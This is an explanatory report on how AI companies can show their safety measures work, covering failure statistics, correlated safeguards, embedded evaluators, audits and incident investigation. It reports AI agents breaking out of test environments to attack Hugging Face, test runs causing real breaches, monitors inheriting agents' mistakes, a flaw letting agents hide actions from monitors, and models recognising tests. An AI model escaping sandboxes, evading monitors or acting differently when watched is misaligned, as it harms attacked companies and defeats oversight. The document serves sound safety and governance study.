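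The operational explanation is often correct but incomplete. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the July break-in at Hugging Face is more about containment than about the attacker, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Sophos sells security products, but the invented reruns support his emphasis on containment, because closing the route stopped every break-in, whichever model the company used.

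After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million more transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is consistent with the operational explanation, but it does not rule out a problem with the models, since an agent in a sealed environment has no opportunity to attack a real company. A company also cannot count on every environment staying sealed, since OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July.

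## What does a record without disasters prove?

A clean record may be partly luck, but it can still rule out some levels of danger, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed by now. How much it rules out depends on how many chances the system has had to fail and how closely those chances resemble future ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose the hypothetical company runs its agent 10,000 times without a serious failure. If every run has the same probability p of a serious failure, and the runs do not affect one another, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small.

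Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit on the failure rate at the value of p that would give only a 5% chance of no failures in n independent trials. That chance is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives np = 2.996. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

For the hypothetical company, the limit is 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be much lower, but the record does not rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 300 failures.

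The rule assumes that someone would have noticed any failure. In the earlier dashboard example, the monitors caught only 60% of staged breaches. If they catch real failures at the same rate, 10,000 apparently clean runs count as 6,000, and the limit rises to 5 in 10,000.

It also assumes that the runs are independent. Ten thousand attempts at the same ten tasks are weak evidence about an eleventh, and agents can influence one another, as they did when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when runs are not independent, a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible reason is that an unbroken series of successes suggests the tests were too alike to be informative.

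### How much testing would be enough?

Testing works well for modest safety targets. To show that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails, a company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. But critical systems on airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating that would take about three billion hours without one.

Two papers from 1993 explained why nobody can test software to that standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, for it to fail. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

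Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports on a military-style command and control program through 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

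Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that if someone knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is just 50%, however long that period was. By the same calculation, 10,000 runs without a failure would leave about a 1% chance of no failures in the next million.

A company's good record with earlier products is also limited evidence that its next one will be safe. If all n systems produced by a development method have been safe, an assessor with no other information should put the chance that the next one will be safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe releases, that is 90%.

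Both papers argued that nobody could confirm that software was extremely reliable before using it for a very long time. Neither claimed that such software cannot exist. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set any fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulator and the program that judged the results.

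### What did later Bayesian work add?

Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, which is what the assessor believed before the tests. A well-founded prior can greatly reduce the testing required. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles.

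The assessor may have no good reason for being 90% sure. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

A company can also seek enough confidence that a system will be safe for the next few months, rather than for its whole life, and then use the results to justify wider use. The 2014 paper *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* describes how this could work in aviation. It notes that Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights, whereas an aircraft might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests could support confidence in a small fleet's first six months, and if those months were safe, they could support using a larger fleet.

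This approach limits the harm from a mistake, as long as use doesn't grow faster than the evidence. If customers' use of an agent doubles every month, each month contains about as many runs as all previous months combined. Someone who relied only on the clean record would therefore estimate each month that the chance of a first failure that month was about 50%.

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives another Bayesian result, for cases where the safety argument itself may be wrong. In its example, an assessor is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is at most one in a billion, but thinks it could be as high as one in 1,000 if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% chance that the argument is mistaken, so lowering the one-in-a-billion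 figure would barely reduce it.

### Why can several layers fail together?

Layered governance seems to avoid the need for a nearly perfect safeguard by combining several ordinary ones. If each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous events, and the misses are independent, 0.1% of those events get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that defeats all three layers, these shared misses amount to 1% of all dangerous events. The other misses sometimes coincide by chance, which adds slightly less than 0.1%. About 11 out of 1,000 dangerous events then get through, instead of one.

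| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if all misses are independent | Joint miss rate if a tenth of each layer's misses are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

A fourth layer adds almost no protection when the layers share a weakness. The company would gain far more by removing that weakness, even if each layer still missed 9% of events on its own.

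Software engineers have tested whether separate safeguards fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, such results occur because programmers tend to make similar mistakes and because some inputs are so difficult that even versions with nothing else in common are likely to get them wrong. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still reports clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability to some degree.

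An AI company's safety layers could fail for the same reasons. If the agent and its monitor belong to the same model family, they may have the same blind spots. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also adopt the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's new monitors did when the company tested them on the Claude Mythos 5 incident. A launch deadline can shorten the tests, the committee's review and the board's discussion. The same chief executive may set the testers' budget, appoint the committee and decide what the directors hear.

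The one-tenth figure in the calculation is invented, and a company cannot assume its own figure is lower just because it has never seen all its layers fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, engineers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

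### How long would it take to see that a reform worked?

Suppose an AI company averages four serious incidents a year, then gives its safety committee the power to stop tests, and the true rate falls to two a year. Halving the rate would be a major success, but the company could not recognise it quickly. Even if the rate had stayed at four, the company would have a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents in any year.

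A standard statistical test shows how long the company would have to wait. Suppose it collects data for T years before the reform and T years after:

- It expects 4T incidents before and 2T after, a difference of 2T.
- If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the variance of each count equals its expected value. The difference therefore has a variance of 6T and a standard deviation of √(6T).
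- A two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power needs an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Power is the chance that the test detects a real change of this size.
- Solving 2T = 2.8 × √(6T) gives T = 11.76.

The company therefore needs roughly twelve years of data from before the reform and another twelve from after it. The total, nearly 24 years, is more than twice as long as OpenAI has existed.

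The calculation approximates the counts with a bell curve, which is reasonable with about 47 incidents before the reform and 24 after. Testing only for an improvement would require about nine years on each side of the reform. But incidents often come in clusters, because one faulty setting can cause several. If clustering doubled the variance, the wait would double. The calculation also assumes that the reform works immediately, that nothing else changes and that the company detects the same share of incidents throughout.

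A board that reviewed the reform after two years would probably find no statistically significant change. That would not show that the reform had failed, because two years of data would usually be too little to detect even a halving of the rate.

### Why is AI worse placed than aviation?

AI companies have a statistical advantage because they may run an agent millions of times in a week, whereas an airliner makes a few flights a day. A hundred million runs with no recorded failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 100 million, if the runs were independent, the monitors caught every failure and future runs resembled past ones.

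The last condition, that the system and its uses stay similar, is the hardest to meet. Airlines fly the same basic design for decades, so the A320's early flights are still relevant to its later ones. AI companies replace their models within months, and customers keep finding new uses for them. The companies also change the monitors that detect failures, so a fall in detected failures may be due to the new monitors instead of the new model.

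Even a small change in conditions can make old evidence lose most of its value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a hypothetical self-driving car that had driven safely in winter and would next drive in the same city in summer. The assessor was 90% confident that summer would be no more dangerous, yet 1,000 clean driving scenarios in winter could replace only about 120 in summer. More winter driving would add little, because the 10% doubt about summer would remain.

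In that example the car did not change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence over to a modified vehicle, but some of them require a reason to believe the modification was an improvement. That belief is much harder to justify for an AI model, because a new model may follow instructions better and also be better at breaking out of a sandbox that contained its predecessor.

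Differences in use matter just as much. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as severe as its first four. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such incidents at about 6 in a billion. But Anthropic's earlier review of 141,006 cyber test runs found six that led to real breaches, a rate thousands of times higher. The larger search probably included many runs in which Claude had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone. It would be a serious mistake to count those runs as evidence that Claude is safe in a badly isolated cyber test. Runs without incidents are similarly weak evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested.

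### What can replace accident statistics?

Companies can learn faster by studying events that happen more often than disasters. If the hypothetical company counted 40 near misses a year instead of four serious incidents, and a reform halved them, the same test would need only about 14 months of data on each side of the reform. This assumes that near misses and serious incidents have the same causes, so that both fall together. Heinrich's fixed ratio is a poor reason to believe that, so the company has to trace the causal path for each kind of near miss. It also has to keep detection and reporting steady.

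Drills with planted failures, such as the staged breaches described earlier, let a company collect data without waiting for an agent to misbehave. The rule of three applies to them too. A monitor that catches 20 out of 20 planted failures could still miss about 14% of such failures. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the company needs about 300 planted failures with no misses.

Drills can also reveal shared weaknesses if the company records which layers miss the same event. In the example with three layers, about 1% of planted failures should get past all of them. An exercise with 100 planted failures would have about a one-in-three chance of showing no such failure. The company would need about 280 planted failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one get past all three layers.

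Drills rely on planted failures resembling real ones. Engineers can only plant failures they have imagined, and staff may try harder if they suspect an exercise. The results also apply only to the model the company tested. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can assess a self-driving car's safety monitor separately from the car. An AI company should likewise repeat its drills when it replaces a model, because the new one may fail in ways the old monitor doesn't recognise. Even a perfect result shows only how well the safeguards respond, not how often the agent will need them.

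A safety case combines different kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its four parts are the safety objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer has to assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, so a clean record alone is not enough. The argument must also explain why past runs are relevant to future ones.

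Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer allows for a year of expected improvements in the tools around the model, and has to write a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance.

But a safety case depends on someone finding the flaws in its reasoning. Critics argue that safety cases can create false assurance because they are hard to write well and to review, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Their sketch uses an illustrative objective of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that the argument for meeting this objective is sound, but thinks the annual chance could be as high as one in 1,000 if it is not. Bishop and colleagues' method of calculation then gives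 an upper bound on the annual chance of about one in 100,000, a hundred times the objective. So the company should put at least as much effort into finding mistakes in the argument as into lowering the risk estimate it produces.

Companies could shorten the wait for accident data by pooling their records. If five companies each had four serious incidents a year and the same reform halved the rate at all of them, they would need about two and a half years of pooled data from both before and after the reform, instead of the twelve years each way that one company would need. They would have to define and detect incidents in the same way. Their incidents would also need to be independent, and they might not be if several companies used the same contractor to build their test environments.

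Comparing companies that adopt a reform early with those that don't could mislead, because early adopters may already be more careful. Regulators could get better evidence by introducing a new requirement at different companies on different dates, preferably in random order, and comparing companies that had adopted it with those still waiting over the same months. Even then, regulators could quickly detect only large effects, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

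Since none of these methods can establish that a complex system almost never fails, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing its surroundings so that it doesn't have to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed greater safety had to add separate protection. An AI company could similarly cap how much its safety case relies on a model's good behaviour, and require network isolation and narrow permissions to provide the remaining protection.

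## Who outside the company checks that its safety governance works?

The people who write a company's safety case are badly placed to find its mistakes, so outsiders have to look for them. Some outsiders grade companies from public documents, while others work inside the companies for months at a time. In September 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. How much these outsiders find depends on what the company lets them see. At present, a company seldom has to act on a bad finding, so their work may not make anyone safer.

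### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute has the least access, and grades companies from public documents and a survey. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence until 3 June. The survey covered topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the internal use of models, and five of the nine companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Seven reviewers, six of them academics, then graded each company in six domains. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the reviewers' grades.

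Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other four companies failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and mission. A good grade is therefore weak evidence that a safety committee examines what it receives or would refuse a release.

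The evidence also ends more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and four months before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. In another domain, companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey.

The index's specific complaints are more useful than its letter grades. The institute notes that outsiders cannot tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent, and it urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. But a company risks only its reputation by ignoring this advice. Even after three earlier editions, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

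### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests miss a lot. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack, which happened during development, supports its argument.

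On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

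METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details.

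According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas METR can publish an unfavourable report but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

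OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess the company's monitoring.
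- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal activity during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors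 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

At the hypothetical company, the approved list would probably include the head of testing but not the engineer who logged the blocked connection. An evaluator who could search all the training logs might still find the entry without his help, but one who had to request particular records would first need to know that the entry existed.

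### What may evaluators publish?

Amodei and OpenAI both said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express based partly on unnamed sources, describes both companies as still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, although it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports.

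The companies were reasonably worried about trade secrets. Details of how a company rewards a model in training may explain why the model cheats, but they may also help a rival train a better one. The problem is that the company usually decides which details are secret. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits this power by defining the permitted redactions narrowly and letting METR object to them in public, as long as METR does not reveal the redacted material.

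Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, include a similar safeguard. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it is a serious obstacle to checking governance, because only the people in the meeting may know why a committee decided that a logged incident, such as an agent trying to connect to another machine, was not a concern.

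Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced mainly cover access and publication. They contain much less about what either company must do about a bad finding.

### The White House accord

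Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight in the accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Technical controls monitor models during training and use. A team inside the company checks whether the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer, and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems.

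This resembles the three lines model with an outside evaluator added. It could help with a problem that several inquiries found in other industries, because directors would hear from someone whose career does not depend on the chief executive. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, and the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

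Anthropic and OpenAI have taken some steps to carry out the accord. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access. Each company also has a board safety committee. Such a committee would be weaker at a company whose founder controls most of the votes.

### Audit laws

A law could make outside checks compulsory. California's SB 53 follows an approach that Singer and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose evidence about it, and public bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Singer and colleagues think California still needs a stronger network of organisations able to do such assessments.

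Two California bills introduced in 2025 address problems that any audit law would face. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued over harm its model had caused. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, and the public would have had to rely on the attorney general to notice the lenient ones.

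### What would a full audit examine?

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, of the organisation AVERI, and 47 co-authors proposed a much more demanding kind of audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

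Auditors would need access to the models' internals and training processes, the company's staff, and its records on governance and the allocation of computing power. Some auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or redacted version.

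Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly concern a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and gives a fuller view of risks across the company.
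- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted and to examine a wider range of systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two infeasible for now. METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond the first level, but the level also depends on how much METR examines and how much it can confirm independently. Without such a scale, "independently audited" would mean little, since it could describe a week of tests on one model or a year inside the company.

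Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organizations could gain work and influence if governments adopted the idea. This is a reason to have someone supervise the auditors. The paper proposes a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The proposed body could take away an auditor's accreditation.

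| Outside check | What the outsiders see | Who chooses and pays them | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute index | Public documents and survey answers | The institute chooses the reviewers | A lower grade and public advice |
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data or model architecture | Anthropic chose METR, and has discussed pilots in which non-profits use their own funds | METR can publish it, with limited redactions |
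| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI chose them | Assessors can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential details |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Whatever the company and auditor agree | The company chooses | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Models, training, governance records and staff | Standard terms would limit the company's choice, and new payment models would reduce dependence on it | The board and executives receive the full report, and regulators sometimes do |

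### Who would pay, and who is qualified?

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to judge it leniently. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* gives an example. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic funds the work directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture under a partnership announced in December 2025. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture far more than its evaluation fee, though Faculty's staff may well be scrupulous. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

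Non-profits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, but they depend on donors and have fewer staff. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article, quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who says the field needs a viable business model. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. A fixed levy on all developers, modelled on nuclear peer inspection, would go further.

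*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI companies set up bodies similar to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched to review its decisions about what users may post. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of that board. They recommend funding that the company cannot take back, and fixed terms for members, who could be removed only for misconduct or a similar cause. Such a body would be harder to intimidate than a contractor, though it would still have to hire people who understand frontier models.

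Few outside evaluators are available, and rules that protect independence and trade secrets reduce the number further. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One measure under discussion in October would have barred evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but each company would need its own team. Anthropic has taken a less restrictive approach with METR, whose embedded team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

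Waiting periods would shrink the pool of evaluators further, because people often move between AI companies and the organizations that study or oversee them. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published the report by Singer and colleagues, one member of its writing group had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, which a young field needs, but an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab next year has much the same conflict of interest as one the lab already pays.

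### Who should investigate a serious incident?

After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research could investigate only the questions and dates that OpenAI agreed to. In a policy brief for GovAI, Zaheed Kara proposes making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a permanent agency to carry out such investigations. The agency could choose its own questions and, if the law let it demand evidence, investigate without the company's permission.

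Kara also wants companies to write a plan for correcting each failure, and someone to confirm that they carry it out. At the hypothetical company, the plan might give the research lead a month to have someone outside her team review every blocked connection. The agency would then return, sample the logs and count the entries that nobody had reviewed. Without that visit, the company could announce a new review procedure and stop following it when the next launch approached.

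Fear of a lawsuit can make a company reluctant to help investigators. ITPro reports that when California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But the lawsuit is also an outside check, and in some respects a more powerful one, because a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and OpenAI cannot choose the judge.

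*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (IAPS, 2024) proposes protecting companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting system and penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting. The obvious objection is that a careless company could escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it. Aviation excludes deliberate violations from the protection it gives people who report, but the same exclusion here would not prevent this, because negligence is usually unintentional.

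A better solution is to keep the developer's report out of court but still let others challenge the developer's conduct. American law treats accident investigations similarly. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but the victims' families can still prove negligence from the facts and witnesses. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the victim of a break-in could not quote the developer's early report in court but could still obtain the agent's logs. The developer would lose the protection if it reported late or left out something important.

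Brundage and colleagues suggest separate protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. They add that this protection should not create a liability gap, in which injured people have nobody to sue. Protecting an evaluator who finds a flaw is less likely to create such a gap than protecting the company that caused the flaw.

### Have outside checks changed what companies do?

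Some of the best evidence comes from security testing. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. It combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that working with American and British government testers led to "real-world security improvements". That is the company's own account, but the outside team clearly found vulnerabilities that OpenAI had missed.

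METR and Redwood found more flaws the following summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary and bar the evaluators from disclosing that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

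The effect of METR's work on Anthropic's reports is harder to judge. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision. METR's comments may have prompted some of the changes, but the dates do not prove that they did. Even if they did, improving the report would not in itself reduce the risk of sabotage.

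Meta's Oversight Board has a longer record, though in content moderation. Yoshino and Lemos report that it has made more than 200 binding decisions about individual posts and more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. These figures are the Board's own, and a company may adopt the recommendations that are easiest to carry out. Still, the Board can point to decisions that Meta had to follow, which no embedded evaluator at an AI company can yet do.

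These AI cases concern software flaws and the wording of a report. None shows an outsider changing who approves a release or what the directors hear, so they are only indirect evidence that outside checks can improve governance.

Publishing a finding doesn't verify that the flaw was fixed, because a company can acknowledge a flaw and wrongly believe it has repaired it. For the attack on ChatGPT Agent, a first check would have taken little work. If an attack works half the time and nothing has changed, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five failed attempts after the repair would be fairly good evidence that the original attack no longer worked. The testers would still need to try variations and repeat the test after major changes to the product.

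Repairs to governance take longer to verify, because a tester has to wait until the company uses the new procedure for a real decision. Apollo's team is due to spend four months at OpenAI, which may be too short to see whether the company acts on the team's findings. Evaluators' contracts could include a paid return visit, and companies could publish when an outsider found each flaw, when the public learned of it, when the company says it fixed it, and who has checked the fix. For the monitoring flaws at OpenAI, a record written on 22 October would have shown that the evaluators found them by 11 August and disclosed them that day, that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, and that neither METR nor Redwood had checked the patches.
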